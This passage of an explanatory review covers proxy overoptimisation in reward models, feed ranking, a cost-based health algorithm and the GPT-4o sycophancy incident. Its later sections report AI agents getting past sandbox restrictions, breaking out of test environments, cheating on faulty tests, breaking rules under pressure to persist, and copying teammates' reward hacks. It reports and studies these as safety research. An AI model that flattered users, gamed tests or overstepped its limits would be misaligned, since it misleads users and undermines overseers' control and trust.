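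Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The measured benefit therefore combines the effects of more comparisons and more varied prompts. Adding comparisons on the same prompts might help less, which limits how far the result generalises.

### Changing weights, selecting outputs and rewriting prompts

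A developer can pursue the same proxy by retraining the model, by selecting among its outputs or by revising its standing instructions. Wahi compares the three in a calculation with five possible outputs and two flawed proxies:

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
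| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. Average true quality starts at 0.31. Wahi represents retraining by the ideal solution to the problem with a KL penalty, and a prompt by a dial that shifts probability along one fixed direction, from a towards e or back, within a limit. The results at the strongest pressure in the calculation are as follows:

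| Method | Highest quality on the way (A) | Final quality (A) | Final quality (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection, n = 4,096 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under proxy A, selection does the most damage because, as in Gans's example, a large pool almost certainly contains the rare output with the highest score, which here is e. Retraining still divides most of the probability among c, d and e, whose scores are fairly similar. The prompt can't raise e without also raising c and d, which limits the damage. Under proxy B, the error lies in a direction the dial can reach, so the prompt loses this protection and ends up worse than retraining.

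The calculation shows that the damage depends on where the proxy's errors lie relative to the changes a method can make. It doesn't rank the three methods by safety, because Wahi chose the endpoints, and retraining under proxy A would also fall to 0.10 if the penalty kept weakening. It also involved no language model, and real prompts may not behave like a dial. Proxy B would be easy to catch in advance, since its scores correlate with quality at −0.43 across the starting outputs, compared with 0.93 for proxy A.

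Products often combine the methods, and the errors can then compound. Suppose a new prompt raises the probability of an overrated output from 0.5% to 5%. The chance that a pool of 16 candidates contains at least one then rises from 8% to 56%. If the developer later trains a model on the selected outputs, the training builds the fault into the model's weights. Limiting the pool size alone would not prevent the prompt from making overrated outputs more likely.

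### Trying again until the tests pass

Selection works differently when the proxy is a verifier that only accepts or rejects. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that write a program, run a set of tests and start again if any test fails. They used two collections of simple programming tasks. Each collection's ordinary tests served as the verifier, and a much more thorough set showed which accepted programs were wrong.

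If a verifier accepts some wrong programs, more attempts can't raise a model's accuracy above the share of its accepted programs that are correct. Weaker models had a lower share, and for many of them it was below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model tested.

Their simple model shows why later successes deserve less trust. With values fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time. It solves the other 42% only 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. This gives:

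| Attempts allowed | Correct program | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted | Net value if an error costs as much as a success earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 0.449 |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 0.472 |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% | 0.461 |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.445 |
| No limit | 72% | 28% | 0% | 0.432 |

A program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. This falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third, because by then nearly all the remaining tasks are hard. The share of tasks solved correctly never falls as attempts increase. More attempts reduce the net benefit only when a wrong program is worse than none, and the best number of attempts then depends on how much worse. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number is two. If it does twice as much harm, the best number is one, and if it does ten times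 as much, the model shouldn't try at all.

The measurements agreed. When an error cost four times what a success earned, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models in that comparison. The best limit was much higher in some other settings, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why the rate of false acceptances rose steeply for some models and slowly for others. The attempts they studied were also independent, whereas a coding agent can learn from earlier attempts how to solve the problem or how to get around the tests.

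### Do more capable systems exploit a proxy more?

A more capable agent can push a proxy harder even when the training procedure stays the same. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and a video game. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and in some cases also varied training time, the precision of actions or the quality of observations.

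In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, but the networks were trained to maximise average speed as a proxy. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which briefly slowed the other cars. Networks above a certain size learned to hold the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because most cars were on the highway, but it lengthened the average commute because the held car never arrived.

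True reward fell in five of the nine cases as agents became more capable, and in four of those five the fall came with an abrupt change of behaviour. A developer who extrapolated from smaller agents would have had little warning. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, though not in the merging example.

The count of five depends on what Pan and colleagues called the true reward. In the blood-sugar task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. The larger network reduced the risk and used more insulin, which many patients would consider an improvement.

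Later results are mixed. Gao and colleagues optimised language models of two sizes and found that the larger one gained less but did not overoptimise more, and that it peaked at almost the same divergence. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a size threshold in one environment, where visible hacking appeared only once models also showed, under direct questioning, a measurable grasp of what the scorer would accept and how to exploit it.

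Coding agents showed the opposite trend in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave them 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests, and the gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for stronger models, though none eliminated it. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, with wide scatter. Longer search didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but it also includes honest failures to make the parts of a program work together, so stronger models may have smaller gaps partly because they program better.

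Combining better scoring with larger models can help. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, rewards based only on outcomes still had the wrong effect on average at 32 billion parameters. Rewards that took account of the answer improved results on average at every model size. Even with the better reward, the cleanest data and the largest model, the hacking rate was still 11.9%.

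Comparisons across models also mix the effects of size and training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, draws no general conclusion about scale from them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) better isolates the effect of training by comparing DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning. The review reports exploit rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. This suggests that the further training caused the increase, although it is one pair of models on one benchmark.

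### What a simulated judge leaves out

A gold model can score a million responses, as it did for Aouad and colleagues, and researchers can change the data or the proxy while judging the results by the same standard. This makes it good for measuring how a learned proxy departs from the source of its labels, but it can't measure how far those labels depart from what people want.

Gao and colleagues asked their language model what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Of 30,000 answers, the highest proxy score went to a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model gave 0.55. Most people would prefer the first answer, even though its gold score was lower.

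The label noise in the experiment also differs from human error. Aouad and colleagues flipped about a third of the labels at random, with closely matched pairs the most likely to flip, and slow logarithmic growth still fitted well. Random mistakes average out as data accumulates, but human mistakes are partly systematic, for example when raters take length as a sign of thoroughness. More comparisons from the same raters would teach a proxy their bias more accurately, and its measured accuracy would go up.

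The decline also occurs outside simulation. Pan and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues in which human judges rated summaries lower after a model had over-optimised its reward model. The location of the peak, however, depends on the proxy, the method and the judge. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

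## What happened when products were optimised for an imperfect measure?

Laboratory researchers can vary how strongly a proxy is optimised and check a gold score at every step. Companies that run feeds, care programmes and chatbots have no gold score, so the evidence about their products comes from surveys, field experiments, medical records and the companies' own accounts. This evidence rarely shows how results change across the full range of optimisation strength, but we can often use it to compare pursuing the same measure less strongly with pursuing a different one.

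### Twitter's ranking and its users' wishes

Social media companies choose which posts to show by predicting how each user will react. A typical ranking algorithm estimates the chance that the user will like a post, repost it, reply to it or linger on it, multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. This weighted engagement is the stated objective. The intended goal is harder to define, but it includes showing people posts they value, so that they keep coming back. A chronological feed, which lists the newest posts from the accounts a user follows, can stand in for the reference policy.

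*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed and with what users said they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like these. Milli and colleagues didn't assign anyone to a feed, so the study measures what the algorithm selects and how people react when they read it, but not the algorithm's lasting effects.

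The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political camps (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about the opposing camp (0.17). Users said they wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more overall (0.06), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (0.18). Twitter's internal tests had shown that the ranking increased the time people spent on the site, so it succeeded by the company's own measure.

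Milli and colleagues also reordered the same tweets, about 20 per person, by how much the user said they wanted them, and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. If the intended goal includes civil debate, stated preference is a flawed proxy too. Favouring the less hostile of equally wanted tweets greatly reduced hostility without narrowing the range of views. The pool was very small, and Twitter's engagement-based ranking had already selected half of it, so a platform choosing from millions of posts might get different results.

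Engagement mixes signals of different quality. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values each user reported. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking promoted were slightly negatively correlated with users' own, at −0.15. In a replication, the mismatch held for Democrats, but Republicans showed a small positive match.

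Likes and reposts matched users' professed values well. Replies hardly matched them, and among Democrats replies slightly contradicted them, perhaps because people often reply to argue. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Lowering that weight would change what the ranking optimises for without making it optimise for engagement any less strongly. The evidence for this explanation is still limited, since it comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test.

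### Facebook's points

In late 2017 people were liking, commenting and resharing less on Facebook. Metz reported for CNN Business, from internal documents, that the company responded in early 2018 by introducing a metric called "meaningful social interactions". The metric gave points to each kind of interaction and took account of the relationship between the people involved. Facebook said it wanted to favour posts that start conversations between family and friends. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives the January 2018 values as 1 point for a like, 5 for a reshare and 15 to 30 for a written comment.

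Starting in 2017, Facebook's algorithm counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes, according to internal documents described in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Mark Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, although each click made the algorithm show similar posts more often. For users who did this, the measure counted dislike in a post's favour, so optimising it less strongly would only have made bad recommendations somewhat less likely.

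In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. According to another 2019 report described by Nieman Lab (2021), the new metric had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

Facebook lowered the weight of every reaction to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set the weight of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. The company's data scientists found that users then got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and one document reported no change in their activity. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for the improvement. If activity did hold up, the old weight had been causing harm without increasing engagement, which was its purpose.

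One fault in the same system did require a limit. Facebook could demote a post it judged harmful by halving its score, but scores had no ceiling. An average post scored a few hundred points and a few posts reached a billion, so the highest-scoring posts could still top the feed after their scores were halved. A cap on scores would have let the demotions work even with every weight unchanged. Live video had a similar problem, since its weight could reach 600 and helped some low-quality videos spread very fast. Facebook capped that weight at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

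People also exploited the points on purpose, so this was partly an adversarial failure. Until the 2020 changes, a comment containing only a full stop was worth 15 likes, and users posted such comments to push posts up the feed.

### Ranking less or ranking differently

Field experiments come closer than internal documents to settling how much a ranking algorithm changes its users. They have tested both kinds of remedy: switching the ranking off and changing what it favours.

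Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, to move some participants to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The samples included 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied X without the platform's help. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and analysed them separately by the feed they had used before.

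Two other teams kept the ranking and used browser extensions to alter its results. In summer 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile or antidemocratic political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants including a control group (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). Some rankers favoured constructive posts, and one added news from credible outlets.

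All four experiments measured affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards supporters of the other party. Researchers usually ask people how warm they feel towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Use of the platform | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off | Substantially less time and activity | No measurable change in polarisation |
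| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on, for people used to a chronological feed | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations | Policy and news views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; no measurable change in polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking off, for people used to a ranked feed | No significant change | No measurable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down | No significant change | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
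| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankers, pooled | Minutes per day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Gap in warmth between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

Replacing Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one in 2020 cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, according to the summary in Iyer (2023), *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. A likely reason is that the ranking penalised bad content as well as rewarding engagement, and the chronological feed did neither.

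Facebook was also changing the ranked feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 emergency changes to limit misinformation about the election. Using separate data, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the ranking, and part of the gap between the two may not exist in ordinary times. This makes the null result harder to apply to the usual ranking, though it doesn't show that the usual ranking polarises people.

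Other experiments support the null result. According to Iyer, eight measures of attitudes did not change when Facebook users saw about a third less content from politically like-minded sources. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that cutting about 70% of the content from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation had no measurable effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found that different YouTube recommendations affected what people watched and for how long but barely changed their political views, though the participants watched only a few videos.

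Blunt restrictions also had drawbacks. When researchers removed all reshared posts from some Facebook feeds, people saw less news from untrustworthy sources, but they also knew less about current events. Princeton SPIA explains that more reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

These null results concern one possible harm, polarisation, in individuals whose friends and favourite writers kept posting as before. If a platform changed everyone's feed, writers might change what they post, and none of these experiments could detect that. A feed can also keep showing people political posts they don't want without changing their opinion of the other party, so the null results don't contradict Milli and colleagues' findings about what users want.

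The asymmetry on X suggests that optimising less may not restore the earlier state. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. Those who switched away kept following the accounts they had already chosen, so the ranking still influenced their chronological feeds. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why turning the ranking on shifted opinions and turning it off did not. They can't rule out that the two groups differed in other ways, because 24% of participants had picked the chronological feed before the experiment. But the explanation also fits the 2020 experiments, where most people had spent years with a ranked feed.

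Changing what the ranking favoured reduced polarisation slightly. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the full index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and seven of the ten preregistered outcomes didn't change significantly. The extensions worked only on desktop computers, so a platform that also changed its mobile feeds might see a larger effect. Piccardi and colleagues found a similar increase in warmth after only a week. When they moved hostile posts up, warmth fell by 2.5 degrees, which makes a chance result less likely.

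Engagement may have fallen despite the finding of "no significant change". Among people who saw fewer hostile posts, the repost rate was 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and the like rate was 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. Differences this large could easily arise by chance in such a small sample, but they would matter to a company if they were real.

Stray and colleagues' larger sample gives a better idea, and its most informative result is that altering the ranking increased time spent on X. If the existing ranking had maximised time on the site, any alteration should have reduced it, as happened on Facebook. X could apparently have had less polarisation and more use at once, but only because its ranking wasn't a perfect maximiser of time.

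Participants also reported slightly worse experiences overall with the new rankers, by 0.038 standard deviations. The ranker that added news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations but lowered the experience score by 0.068. The one that favoured constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation almost as much, by 0.042, without significantly lowering the experience score. To choose between them, a company would have to decide how much it values each outcome.

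These experiments compared only full ranking with no ranking, so they can't show whether results peak somewhere in between, as they did in the experiments with reward models. For particular harms, such as the promotion of posts that make people angry, the evidence favours using a different measure.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many health systems in the United States use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. The software is meant to find the patients who need help most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a widely used product that instead predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

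The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large teaching hospital, where the top 3% by risk score qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so a score that predicted cost accurately understated how ill they were.

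*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The estimate comes from hypothetically replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until both groups are equally ill at the threshold.

A weaker optimiser would not have removed the bias. Suppose one group of patients costs three-quarters as much to treat as another group that is equally ill. Members of the first group must then be a third sicker to reach any cut-off, whether it admits the top 3% or the top 10%. A lottery, the weakest possible optimisation, would have given Black patients about 12% of the places, because they made up about 12% of the sample. That is fewer places than they got under the biased score, and the lottery would also have given many places to people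 in good health.

Changing the label, the quantity the software learns to predict, worked much better. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the software's manufacturer on a score that combined predictions of health and cost. Under the original score, Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. The new score reduced this excess by 84% in the manufacturer's national data on about 3.7 million patients.

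The new label has some of the old one's weakness, because doctors can only record the conditions of patients they see. A group with poor access to care will have undiagnosed illnesses. But a hospital can investigate these missed diagnoses by testing a sample of patients, which it can't do for the gap between cost and need. It can also keep the optimiser at full strength while it improves the label.

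### A chatbot that flattered its users

With chat assistants, it is harder to separate the effect of the measure from the effect of how strongly it was optimised. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published guidelines for model behaviour, and liked by users. The goal is an assistant that is useful and honest, and no single signal measures that.

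On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Within days, OpenAI admitted in a first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

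OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the training in more detail. The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a share w of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w, so they tie at w = 0.4. Now suppose w starts at 0 and three changes each raise it by 0.15. The honest answer still scores higher after any one or two of them, so a team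 that tested each change separately would find nothing wrong. After all three, w is 0.45 and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.735 to 0.71.

The same numbers help to separate the measure from the pressure. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and OpenAI trains the model with a KL penalty weighted by λ, as in Gans's example, so that a smaller λ means more pressure:

| Weight on approval (w) | Flattering answer at λ = 0.05 | Flattering answer at λ = 0.01 |
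|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 0.45 | 62% | 92% |

Stronger optimisation nearly eliminates flattery when approval has the lower weight, but makes flattery the normal response when approval has the higher weight. Weaker optimisation would have limited the damage from the higher weight, but also given up most of the benefit of the lower one.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem because none of them measured it independently. The company's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which is much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. People who enjoy flattery will approve of it in a trial as readily as in the training data, so the trial was likely to repeat the proxy's error.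 Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead of these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The company withdrew the model quickly. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded from the model's behaviour in use that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

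Outsiders can't tell whether less training on the same signals would have been enough, because OpenAI hasn't published the weights or how far the update moved the model. In its two accounts, OpenAI attributes the problem mostly to the mix of signals. Restoring the old model undid the training on that mix, which worked as an emergency fix but didn't settle how to use the ratings. OpenAI still considers them useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

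Most of the company's planned fixes concern measurement. It said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and let poor behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. Long-term satisfaction may be a better guide than immediate thumbs-up ratings, because people have time to discover that a flattering answer was bad advice. But this measure still relies on the judgement of the people being flattered, and some of them may never discover that the advice was bad.

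## Do AI agents overstep when they pursue a task persistently?

Companies choose a feed's ranking and a chatbot's reward signals before most users see the result. An agent keeps optimising while it works, and developers make agents persistent because persistence makes them better at long tasks.

### More attempts, more routes

An agent can reach its stated objective by an acceptable route or by an unwanted one, meaning a route that breaks a rule or does damage the user wouldn't accept. Suppose each attempt has probability s of finding an acceptable route and probability h of finding an unwanted one, and the agent takes whichever it finds first. The chance that it has taken an unwanted route within k attempts is

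h/(s + h) · [1 − (1 − s − h)ᵏ].

With h at 1%, this gives:

| Attempts allowed | Easy task (s = 20%) | Hard task (s = 1%) | Impossible task (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 4.7% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 43.4% | 63.4% |

Extra persistence adds almost no risk on an easy task, because the agent nearly always finds an acceptable route first. But if a task has no acceptable solution, an agent that never gives up will eventually take an unwanted route. This is also why Stroebl and colleagues found late successes less trustworthy than early ones.

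The calculation keeps h constant, although h may rise as the agent learns what is blocking it. It also assumes that the agent takes any route it finds. If the agent recognises unwanted routes and reports the problem instead of taking them, h is zero and persistence only takes more time and money.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built to work alone for very long periods behaved when the company gave some staff access to it. The model was capable enough to disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When it ran into a restriction, it often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the environment it was confined to, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user.

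In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour getting past the restrictions that blocked outside access, a step on which earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission but couldn't undo the side effect of the model's persistence, because other participants had already seen the submission and several later record entries built on it.

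OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents like this. It then turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together produce a result the user would never approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions late in long sessions, and that training them to remember made them follow their limits for longer. Some overstepping may therefore come from forgetting a limit, which the simple calculation leaves out.

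When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated all the ones they missed as low in severity. It restored limited access, and by 20 July 2026 it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks. OpenAI gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how common the problem was or how much each change helped. The company kept a model that works for long periods and changed its training and supervision, rather than return to one that gives up early.

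### Tasks that nobody can complete within the rules

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and reasoning to spend on a task that might be impossible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

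In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a security test that a misconfiguration had accidentally made impossible. A model tried so persistently to cheat that its efforts reached beyond the institute's own systems and set off a security alert, though they did no damage. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise concludes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or the easier paths are blocked.

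Incidents like these can't separate the effect of persistence from the effects of other features of the model and the task. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) isolated it experimentally in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*. They gave agents three office tasks that were impossible without breaking a documented rule. The first was to bring a store of records below a size limit, which required deleting records under a legal hold. The second was to release software that the release manager hadn't approved. The third was to send a partner a customer list that included people whose data a privacy policy didn't clear for sharing. The agent could always stop, report the problem and leave everything intact.

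To increase persistence, the researchers added a line telling the agent to see the task through, and reminded it to keep going whenever it tried to stop early, up to six times. Automatic checks on the final state of the files, without an AI judge, determined whether the agent had broken the rule. Across four models, these prompts doubled the share of runs with a violation, from 29.2% to 58.3%.

Some runs also included a scripted user, who replied each time the agent finished a step of its plan or tried to stop. The user sent a note that there was no response, told the agent to continue, said "I trust you", or asked whether the agent was confident in its last action and why. The violation rates were as follows:

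| Condition | Three open models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No extra push, no user | 38.9% | 0% |
| Extra push, no user | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Extra push, silent user | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Extra push, user says to continue | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Extra push, user expresses trust | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Extra push, user asks for reasons | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Even without the extra push, the software that ran the agents included an instruction to keep working until the task was complete, so the rates without the push are not a neutral baseline. Even so, GPT-5.6 Luna, the only commercial model, broke no rules in 48 runs without the researchers' push. Of its 28 violations with the push, 17 were in the records task, 11 in the customer-list task and none in the release task.

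Lee and colleagues conclude that only a questioning user reduces violations to roughly the level seen without the extra push, but their data support a weaker claim. For the open models, the questioning user did better than the silent one by only 8 runs in 144, and much of the improvement over an unattended agent appeared even when the user's message contained only a note that the user was silent. In runs with a user, the agent's first change to a file or database was also held for approval, and the interruptions themselves may have helped. The clearest difference between users is that the open models were much more likely to break a rule when the user expressed trust than when the user asked for reasons.

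That matters because people supervise agents less as they get used to them. Lee and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%.

Instructing agents to keep notes on what they were doing and what each decision was based on provided part of the benefit of a questioning user. With no user present, the instruction lowered violations from 51.4% to 35.4% across the three models it was tested on. The rate with a questioning user was 25.0%. One of the three models, gpt-oss-20b, kept the notes in every run but broke the rules just as often as before.

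Persistence did make the agents better at tasks they could complete. On ten hard optimisation problems, the reminders raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%, and agents made about two and a half times as many tool calls. Average solution quality rose from 0.650 before any reminder to 0.780 after six, with almost no gain after the fourth. Lee and colleagues didn't measure how violations grew from one reminder to the next, so nobody knows whether stopping at four would have prevented some of them.

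All three tasks were impossible within the rules, so the 58.3% figure doesn't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work. That rate depends on how often people set such tasks without realising it.

### When agents share their shortcuts

Attempts also add up across agents. If one of a hundred agents finds an unwanted route and the others can read its work, they don't have to find the route themselves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

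The agents got programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. They were instructed not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to abort and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could either submit a correct program that failed the test or report the faulty test. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, the commercial model in Lee and colleagues' study.

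When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents not given it. Both groups had the same rule against cheating. Making the stated objective more prominent was enough to lead many agents to pursue it at the expense of the rule.

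When agents could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. They appear to have learned both how to cheat and that cheating was acceptable. The acceptance mattered, because adding only a line saying that an audit had reversed it cut copying of an identical cheat from 96% to 68%. Seeing how to cheat also mattered, because many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

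Teammates' failures alone also led some agents to cheat. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when the record was empty.

In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheat and let each agent see six neighbours' work, without labels showing what the system had accepted. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept the share to 12%. The habit didn't carry over to a second problem in that setting, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within a single conversation, however, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record.

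These experiments measure how cheating spreads, without varying persistence. They cover only programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But they show that limiting how long each agent works may not limit how strongly many agents optimise an objective when they can build on one another's attempts.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Claude model or set-up, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

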